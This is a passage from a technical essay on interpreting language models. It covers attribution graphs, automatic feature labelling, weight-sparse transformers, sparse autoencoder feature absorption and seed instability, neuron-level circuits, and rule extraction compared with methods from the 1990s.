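| Features included | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

The last row comes from an experiment on prompts about cities in the other 49 states. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for the original city, state or capital and amplified the matching features from the Dallas graph. A swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". Random features never worked, and features chosen only for their influence worked for 6 states. The test was generous, since a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes worked, but the gap is large enough to show that the labels identify the right features.

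The human diagram did almost as well with 21 features as the program did with 458, so a successful swap doesn't show that a diagram is complete. The method also works less well on some subjects. Birardi and Paulo tried swaps between all pairs of states, and 73% succeeded. The rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. Swaps using random features succeeded in under 8% of cases in every subject.

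Patel and colleagues used a simpler procedure. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600. They compared the automatic groups with human ones on the 15 graphs that people had annotated. The automatic groups drew on the 50 most influential features in each graph, which made them similar in size to the human groups. A language model read a group's description and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. In a similar test with texts instead of features, both scored 82%.

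These scores probably overstate the quality of the automatic groups. GPT-5 mini formed the groups from written descriptions, and the first test used written descriptions to check them. People had also considered how features were connected, which the test doesn't measure. The procedure ignores connections, as well as each feature's layer and position in the prompt.

The procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and in the third, pruning had already removed them. But researchers already knew what to look for in this task. They also know a good deal about the mechanism for arithmetic, yet Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to show it.

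A further approach groups parts of the model by what they do across several prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. For each neuron they computed how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Two neurons belong together only if they are similar in both respects, so the program combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean:

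similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the result is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. If b is zero, the result is also zero, which keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

The groups passed some causal tests. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect. The program assigns the contents of each group, but a person still has to choose the number of groups, which determines how long the explanation is. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for this task.

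### Training a model to be readable

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are small to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

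They then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model picks between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, one model needed 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the mark and copies its type.

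That explanation is better than an attribution graph because it covers the whole task instead of one prompt and includes why the model attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph with frozen attention would omit. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the rest of the model couldn't easily compensate.

Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model started to close long nested lists incorrectly. The circuit's diagram has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers removed parts they considered redundant by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Each circuit they interpreted took about a day of work.

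Even single weights may be readable in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current processors are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

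Craven's objection to special training applies here, because a readable model trained separately may work differently from the ordinary one that people use. Someone willing to use the sparse model itself would avoid this problem, since the explanation would describe the model they use, but few people would be willing to do so at the current cost.

Gao and colleagues suggest that sparse and ordinary models may learn similar mechanisms, so researchers could use the sparse ones to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. Long lists caused errors in both sparse models and ordinary models of similar ability. This gives the idea some support, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

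The other reply is to tie the sparse model to an existing ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective rewarded good performance on runs that started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect. This is the better answer to Craven because researchers can test its claims about the original model by experiment. The evidence so far is two examples in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

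### How the size grows

The 1990s complaint was about growth, so how today's explanations grow with longer prompts, larger models and harder tasks matters more than their size on short prompts. Much less is known about this growth. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs grow with prompt length, but they do not plot the size of pruned graphs against prompt length, model size or task difficulty.

At 100 active features per token, the full graph for a 1,000-token prompt could have up to 100,000 active features and 5 billion pairs of features. The pruned graph could grow much more slowly with prompt length, because most of a long text may be irrelevant to the next word. On longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph outwards from the output, always expanding the most influential nodes, and stop at a fixed number. Anything they haven't expanded counts as error, so the graph stays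 small but is less complete, much as TREPAN's limit on tree size kept its trees small but made them less faithful to the network.

The evidence on model size is mixed. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 235 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The transcoder for the 18-layer research model used 88 and had an error of about 11.5%. Researchers control the number of active features through the sparsity penalty, so that number alone would be weak evidence. But allowing more active features should reduce the error, and Haiku's transcoder had a higher error despite using more of them. This suggests that the larger model is harder to describe, although the two transcoders also had different training data, and Haiku's may have been too small.

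Weight-sparse models show that explanations don't have to grow with the network. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and their circuits for the same tasks got smaller. Craven observed the opposite with unit-by-unit rules, though the Gao result covers only a small range of sizes.

Task difficulty could be the most serious problem. Closing a quotation and naming a state capital have short explanations that people can state in advance. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, even on optimistic assumptions. They also think such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. A direct test would fix a level of completeness and count the nodes needed to reach it on prompts of increasing length and difficulty.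 Counting nodes at a fixed pruning threshold wouldn't be enough, because graphs for harder prompts might stay the same size but explain less.

### Letting language models read the graphs

If explanations become too large for people to read, language models could read them instead. Arora and colleagues argue that language models will be essential even if researchers fully work out a model's mechanisms, because someone still has to translate the result into human language. In their test, an expert and a language model each described eight groups of neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict the groups' behaviour. Predictions of what activated the groups correlated with the true values about equally well using the expert's descriptions (0.78) and the language model's (0.77). Predictions of the groups' effects were better with the language model's descriptions (0.81) than with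 the expert's (0.65). However, the language model had 20 attempts at each description, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on this same test.

Language models can get through more graphs than people can. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model choose ten for people to look at. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes hypotheses about each component of a circuit and designs experiments to test them. But success on small circuits may not carry over to large graphs. The 84 test circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) average 1.94 components and have at most 10.

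Machine reading would also make the old rule sets easier to understand. A language model could summarise SUBSET's 322 promoter rules in a paragraph, an option nobody had in 1993. That paragraph would be easy to read, but it would be another approximation of the network, less exact than the rules, and someone would have to measure its fidelity. The same is true of a summary of an attribution graph. Craven's trade-off between size and fidelity would still apply, but the summary would lose fidelity in a way that the graph's scores don't measure.

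The labels may also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from examples of text, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find such mistakes because they could run every two-digit addition. A language model labelling a feature from five examples could easily make the same mistake, and most subjects have no complete list of inputs to check the label against.

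The summary may also leave out whatever is surprising. Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini to produce a cohesive graph that brings out the main meaning of the prompt, and to drop groups with no clear connection to its reasoning or likely answer. They also tell GPT-5 mini what the model is about to answer. These instructions favour the explanation a reader would have guessed. Goodfire's study of the Greater-Than task found that a feature responding to phrases like "pros and cons" affected the choice of year. An annotator following Patel and colleagues' instructions might well discard that feature as irrelevant.

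The most useful test would check whether a summary helps someone predict what the model does on new prompts or after an intervention, as the bracket circuit did. If a language model makes the predictions, the test needs a control without the summary, because most language models can predict "Austin" without any explanation of how another model reached it.

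## Do learned features supply the meaningful units that neurons lacked?

Learned features are usually easier to name than single neurons, which removes part of what made the rules extracted in the 1990s unreadable. But the names are less reliable than they look, and retraining a feature dictionary on the same model can produce many features that differ from the first set. When researchers write rules in terms of these features, a single feature can still need about a hundred rules.

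### The case for features

In 1996 Craven offered an explanation for hidden units that mean nothing by themselves. Hidden units let a network use what he called "derived features", combinations of inputs that make the final decision easier, but networks often spread these features over many units. He called this a distributed representation, a term he took from Geoffrey Hinton's work in the 1980s. It is very close to what researchers now call superposition.

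Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to try to recover the separate concepts that neurons mix together, and then use those concepts as the units of an explanation. If rules over hidden units made no sense because the units mixed concepts, then rules over the separated concepts should make sense.

The earlier example of three concepts stored in two neurons shows how a rule can be simpler when written over features. The concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an output should be on whenever the second concept is present. The first neuron's activation is −0.5 when that concept is present alone, and 0.5 when the first concept is present too. A rule with the condition "the first neuron is negative" works only in the first case, so a correct rule has to weigh both neurons together. Written over features, the rule is "the second concept is present",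 which holds in both cases.

Features could also help with Craven's complaint that rule sets grow with the network. If two hidden units are identical, a sparse autoencoder needs only one feature to represent both, because they are always active together.

All of this assumes that the features in a dictionary really are the model's concepts and that people can tell what each one is.

### Scoring the labels

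Researchers usually score labels using a language model. The model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label. It then gets the label and a set of new texts, and must pick out which of them activate the feature. If the label is "Polish surnames" and the model sorts 18 of 20 texts correctly, the score is 90%. In a more demanding version, the model predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the true values.

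Interventions provide better evidence, because they test whether a feature does what its label implies. In the earlier experiments on arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku and state capitals in Gemma-2-2B, the features mostly passed this test. So at least some labels are right in models that people use or could use, which is more than anyone showed for hidden units in the 1990s.

A high label score shows that a label fits a feature's activity, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it for anything. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automatic labelling still produced plausible labels. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it responds to the same word in similar ways each time. An autoencoder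 can therefore find a direction that is active on "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will score well. A fair evaluation has to compare a trained model's scores with those of a random one.

### Features with hidden exceptions

A feature can fail to activate on texts that match its label, even when the label fits every text that does activate it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that this happens systematically in sparse autoencoders.

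In feature splitting, a general concept divides into several narrower features. One dictionary, for example, had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, since a reader can recognise both and group them. In feature absorption, the general feature survives but stops responding to certain cases, and more specific features respond to them instead.

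The cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. The word "short" contains both, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the sum of the two. It has two ways to do so:

| Solution | Active features on "short" | Activations | Penalty (sum of activations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
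| Absorbed | One feature pointing halfway between the two directions | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty. In that solution, the general feature must not activate on "short", or the reconstruction would contain the S direction twice, so the feature's actual rule is "starts with S and isn't 'short'".

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated this with artificial data, which they built from four known concepts in a 50-dimensional space. They trained an autoencoder with four features on this data. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When they made one concept appear only with another, the feature for the more general concept acquired this kind of exception. The autoencoder still recovered the two independent concepts perfectly. Chanin and colleagues also proved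 that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

They then looked for it in Gemma-2-2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter. For comparison, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted directly to labelled activations) for each letter. No sparse autoencoder they tested had features that matched the probes. One feature in the fourth layer looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the feature's activations that are correct and the share of S words it catches.) If the feature activated only on S words, that score would mean it missed about a third of them.

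The main feature missed "short", among other words. A different feature, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the S probe as the main feature's direction, but it was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the S direction to the residual stream. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore did represent the fact that "short" starts with S, but in the dictionary this information was part of a feature that anyone would label "short".

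The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones and some they trained themselves on two other small models. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases in which one other feature clearly takes over and the main feature does not activate at all. Spelling is convenient for this test because anyone can check the right answer for every word. Nobody has a complete list of cases for a concept such as deception, so the cases a feature misses would be much harder to find.

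Because of absorption, the same step in a circuit can appear as different features on different prompts. For most words that start with S, a graph could show a "starts with S" feature contributing to the answer "S", but for "short", the contribution would come from the feature for that word. These experiments used sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, but transcoders are also trained to use fewer active features, so they probably have the same problem.

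Exceptions also make a complete description longer. A feature with 50 absorbed words has a short label, but its true rule has 50 extra conditions. Written out, that rule would look much like the long conjunctions that biologists couldn't use in 1993.

### A different dictionary each time

If a dictionary contained the model's own concepts, training it again should give roughly the same features. Zhou's standards for extracted rules included this kind of consistency. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested it by changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and several types of sparse autoencoder. An older type, which penalises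 the sum of the activations, was more consistent than the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied the same problem feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with identical data and settings but different seeds. Each had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. That is a real match, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a feature i in one of the runs, the reappearance rate is

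pᵢ = (number of other runs containing a match for i) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but their dictionary was eight times larger and came from a much larger model, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The matching method probably doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they required each feature to have its own partner in the other run.

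The features that reappeared also had 4.5 times as many perfect label scores as those that almost never did. Their labels more often described phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. The unstable features responded mainly to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

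Stable features also contributed more. Because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction and worsened the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

This is fairly encouraging for the argument, at least for a dictionary of that size. Keeping only the features that reappear across seeds would lose little of the model's behaviour and give better labels. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries by pooling features from several runs, removing duplicates, keeping the features most likely to reappear and briefly training the result. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. During further training, though, some features drifted back towards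 less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

They attribute the instability to regions of the activation space that have no preferred set of axes. Two autoencoders might cover such a region with different features, just as two maps of the same area can use different axes and work equally well. In support of this, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked about as well on another run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs.

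However, the shared region is large. By the researchers' measure, unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions and stable ones about 80%. Two unrelated regions that each covered 60% of a space would overlap a good deal anyway, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be for a region of ten dimensions. If the explanation is right, two sets of rules written over those features could describe the same model equally well and share hardly any terms, and no experiment on the model would show which set was correct.

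Dictionaries also leave things out. The transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base missed 27% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, and no rule written over its features can account for that part. A larger dictionary would miss less, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in both wider dictionaries and sparser ones, so enlarging a dictionary to capture more of the model can make its existing labels less accurate.

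### Are neurons good enough after all?

The case for features also assumes that neurons are bad units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. It is a companion to *ADAG*, their paper on grouping neurons automatically.

They used a standard grammar test in which, for example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like", not "likes". For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs of examples to rank the units by their influence on the choice of verb, and kept the top k as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they then checked whether the model kept its preference for the right verb when they set everything outside the circuit to its average value, and lost it when they did the same to the circuit instead.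 The best kind of unit is the one that passes both checks with the smallest k.

About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured features, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, researchers had often treated an MLP's outputs to the residual stream as its "neurons". Each output is a weighted sum over all the MLP's hidden units, so there is little reason to expect any single output to be meaningful. Circuits made of the actual hidden units were about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from how units were ranked. The usual method averages gradients over several points between two inputs, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used a single backward pass through a version of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen, much as in an attribution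 graph.

They also repeated Anthropic's example about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the label, but the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

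These results weaken one argument for features. If neuron circuits are just as small, dictionaries aren't what makes circuits small, and neurons have the advantage of leaving no error terms. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with plain neurons. The results also give some reason to doubt that unit-by-unit extraction failed because neurons are hopeless units, at least for modern models. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent MLP designs may have made neurons sparser, so the finding might not apply to the networks of 1993.

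But a small circuit can still be hard to read. The test counts the units that matter on a task, so a neuron with three unrelated roles counts once when only one of those roles matters there. The labels in the Dallas example show some of this mixing. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is labeled "words ending in 'un'". A reader can guess why each is active on this prompt, but a rule that used them for all inputs would be hard to follow. The researchers' explanation also left out most of the 257 neurons.

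The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. On the grammar task, a circuit needed about 100,000 of them to keep just over 80% of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they then grouped the neurons.

### Writing rules over features

Writing rules over the learned features and counting them tests the argument directly. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) do this for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, which they present as a continuation of earlier research on rule extraction. They extract rules for attention, the part of the model that attribution graphs freeze. The rules are meant to hold for all inputs and to explain why the model attends where it does.

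They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head, with 2,048 features per head. Each of these output features needs an explanation in terms of input features, which come from an existing dictionary of 24,576 features for the residual stream. Two quantities determine whether an output feature is active at the current token:

total = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ  and  aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here vᵢ measures how strongly the content of token i promotes the output feature. The score sᵢ measures how well token i matches the current token's query, and aᵢ is the share of attention token i receives as a result. Both vᵢ and sᵢ break down into contributions from input features, which the researchers can read from the weights.

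The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram, which requires one thing earlier in the text and another at the current token. For example, one first-layer feature is active on "then" if "If" came earlier. A feature that responds to more varied text needs a list of such rules and is active if any of them applies.

Other features need absence rules. One is active on "com" at the end of a web address, when "://" came before it, but not if the address contains "twitter". The word "twitter" hardly counts against the feature directly. Its value is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". What it does is take attention away. The table shows how this works with made-up numbers, in which "://" has a value of 2 and the other tokens have a value of 0:

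| Token | Score sᵢ | exp(sᵢ) | Attention without "twitter" | Attention with "twitter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "://" | 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| "twitter" | 3 | 20.1 | | 0.71 |
| Another token | 0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Total for the feature | | | 1.76 | 0.52 |

If the feature needs a total of 1 to be active, adding "twitter" switches it off, even though "twitter" itself contributes nothing to the total.

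A counting rule depends on how many times a token occurs. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active the more often "games" has appeared. Attention can produce this effect because the shares of attention must add up to 1. If each "games" has a score of 0 and the start of the text has a score of 2, one occurrence gets 12% of the attention and five occurrences get 40% between them.

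With 24,576 input features, the search for rules covers about 600 million pairs of an earlier and a current feature for each output feature. To narrow it, the researchers first took the 100 earlier features that promote the output feature most. For each of those, they took the 100 current features that attend to it most, which left 10,000 pairs. They then ranked the pairs by their weights or by gradients on a small set of examples. Like the shortcuts used in the 1990s, this one makes the search feasible but risks missing rules.

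To test the rules, they sampled 100 features from each head and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given text. About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and still fit less well than those in early layers.

Exceptions were common. For most of the features, the researchers found a distracting input feature that works as "twitter" does. For the first layer alone, they report over a quarter in one passage and over a third in another. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. When the researchers added a distracting word to first-layer examples, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. These exceptions don't show up in the texts that activate a feature most, because the feature isn't very active on texts with a distractor. Someone labelling the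 web-address feature from its most activating texts would therefore miss the effect of "twitter".

Friedman and colleagues point out that their test was also easy in one way. They compared the texts that activated each feature most with random texts that didn't activate it at all. Random texts are seldom near misses, so this comparison would rarely reveal that a rule applies too broadly. Absorption goes unnoticed for the same reason, since it too involves texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. The test also reduced each activation to on or off, which Craven had warned makes rules inaccurate when units take intermediate values.

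Another weakness is that each rule uses one feature per token, while real attention scores add up contributions from many pairs of features. The match between "if" and "then" may raise the score while the distance between them lowers it, and a list of separate rules can't express that balance. Conjunctive rules had similar trouble describing hidden units, which also add up evidence. In the 1990s, m-of-n rules described such sums better, and something similar may be possible for attention. The researchers suggest training the input and output features together in a way that favours short rules.

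Even with good units, describing a whole network could take an enormous number of rules. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If each head had 2,048 features and each feature needed 100 rules, attention alone would take about 29 million rules, not counting the MLPs. SUBSET's 322 rules for a whole DNA network were already too many to read. Nobody would need to read all 29 million, since only a few features matter on any one text. But rule extraction usually aimed to describe the whole network, and this description would be far larger than any from the 1990s.

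### Rules for when a unit matters

Another way to combine rules with a model's internals is to leave aside what a unit represents and describe when the model depends on it. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, call their version MechaRule. They tested it mainly on arithmetic and on attempts to get past a model's safety training. The arithmetic version covers sums, differences, products and quotients of numbers up to 299, and works as follows:

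1. A language model compares problems that the model under study got right with ones it got wrong. It proposes true-or-false properties that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A program combines these into rules that predict success.
2. These rules divide the problems into two groups, and gradients provide a list of candidate units.
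3. The program replaces a whole group of units with their average values and checks how many answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. If too few change, it drops the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and repeats the test, until only single units are left. A unit qualifies if replacing it could plausibly change at least 20% of the outcomes in either group of problems.
4. For each unit that qualifies, the program learns a new rule that predicts on which problems replacing the unit will change the outcome.

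When few units matter, testing units in groups takes far fewer tests than testing each one separately. Finding 40 important units among 43,000 takes roughly 400 tests in the ideal case, because locating each important unit takes only about ten halvings.

The table gives the arithmetic results. A rule counts as good if its predictions correlate at 0.70 or higher (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) with the actual changes on problems held out from training.

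| Model | Accuracy | Units found | Units with a good rule | Right answers that some unit can spoil | Wrong answers that some unit can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

So in the largest model, most of the units that arithmetic depends on have a rule for when it depends on them. That is encouraging for rules in a language model with seven billion parameters, but the table needs careful reading. Its last two columns count a problem if replacing any one of the units changes the outcome. To raise the model's accuracy by 72.8%, somebody would therefore have to know which of 135 units to replace on each problem. The 100% for GPT-J covers only the 2% of problems that it could solve.

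The number of good rules also depends on how the researchers score them. When they selected and scored the rules for Qwen2-7B on all the data, 41 reached the threshold instead of 114. Rules normally do better on the data used to choose them, so the count of 114 may be partly due to the particular problems in the test set.

Sovrano and colleagues checked the fast search against an exhaustive one that replaced every candidate unit separately. For right answers in arithmetic, the fast search used 2% to 4% as many tests. It found every unit that could spoil at least half the answers in one of the groups, but only about three-quarters of the qualifying units in the two larger models. For wrong answers, it found only 24 of the 207 units that could correct enough of them. The effect of such a unit often disappears when the program replaces it together with many others.

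They also tested whether the initial rules matter. Across both tasks and all three models, the search produced 399 units with good final rules when it started from real rules and 124 when it started from scrambled ones. The difference arose because starting from real rules turned up more units overall. Of the units for which the program wrote any rule, 27% had a good one when the search started from real rules, compared with 51% when it started from scrambled ones. The initial rules therefore help to locate important units, but there is no sign that they make those units easier to describe.

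MechaRule doesn't test whether learned features are a better vocabulary, because it doesn't use them. Its units are the numbers that an MLP writes to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues got circuits 100 times larger with units of this kind than with real neurons. The rules are written in terms of properties of the arithmetic problem, which people already understand. Each rule describes when replacing a unit changes the result, not when the unit is active or what it computes. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that the units are necessary under their intervention, not that they are sufficient or that the mechanism is a set of rules.

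### What labels replace

A rule for one feature refers to other features, so a reader has to look up more rules to know when it applies. Unit-by-unit extraction dealt with this by replacing each hidden unit with its own conditions until only inputs remained. The same substitution would be unworkable for a language model. Suppose a feature has 100 rules, each rule mentions two earlier features, and each of those has 100 rules over words. Substitution could then produce as many as 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, rules over words for that one feature.

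Readers avoid this by stopping at the labels, so that "Canadian city" replaces all the rules beneath it. This is an improvement on the 1990s, when a rule that mentioned hidden unit 17 usually gave the reader no meaningful label to stop at. The vocabulary problem is therefore easier, but much of what remains is now in the labels. They have the meaning that even an accurate rule for a hidden unit could lack, but they can omit exceptions. "Starts with S" omits the exception for "short", and "end of a web address" omits the one for Twitter. The usual ways of writing and scoring labels would miss both.

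## Does explaining one prompt at a time avoid the problem?

Explaining one prompt at a time avoids part of the problem, because the explanation no longer has to grow with everything the model has learned. This is enough for some purposes, such as finding out why a model gave a particular wrong answer, but not for showing that a model never does something.

Unlike most of the older rule sets, an attribution graph covers only one prompt, and most of the information a model stores is irrelevant to any one prompt. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average token activates about one feature in 128,000. If Haiku stored ten times as many facts, it wouldn't use ten times as many to name the capital of Texas.

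Explaining one input at a time would also have made the rules of the 1990s easier to read. SUBSET extracted 322 promoter rules with about five conditions each, but a biologist who asked why the network had classified one stretch of DNA as a promoter would probably have needed only a few of the rules. So attribution graphs owe part of their advantage over the older rule sets to their narrower scope.

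### How much an explanation covers

Researchers can narrow an explanation by covering fewer prompts or by covering fewer of the steps.

| Explanation | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt | These steps produced this output on this prompt. | The full attribution graph for the Dallas prompt |
| Partial | These steps were among those that produced the output. | The path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" |
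| Behaviour-level | These steps produce the behaviour on a whole set of prompts. | An ACDC circuit for Greater-Than |
| Whole-network | These rules give the network's answer on any input. | SUBSET's rules for promoters |

Most published diagrams cover a single prompt and show only part of the model's computation on it. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that features for Dallas also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. The path through Texas is real, but a reader who saw only that path would miss the direct one.

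Explaining a behaviour takes more evidence than explaining one prompt, because similar prompts can produce different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the languages seemed to share. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the graphs would have understated how much the three computations had in common.

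In other cases, graphs have less in common than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A node labelled "say 'during'" in one graph may therefore play no part when the model writes the same word elsewhere.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but may not operate in others.

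Their best-known example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before starting the second line, Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the planned words.

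The one-quarter figure depends on what the researchers found satisfying, and they say the success rate is hard to quantify precisely. The figure still counts against the per-prompt argument. Researchers can build a graph for any prompt and prune it to a manageable size, but for about three in four prompts they didn't learn much from it. Explaining one prompt at a time solves the problem of size, but it doesn't ensure that the graph contains the interesting part of the computation.

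### What the graphs leave out

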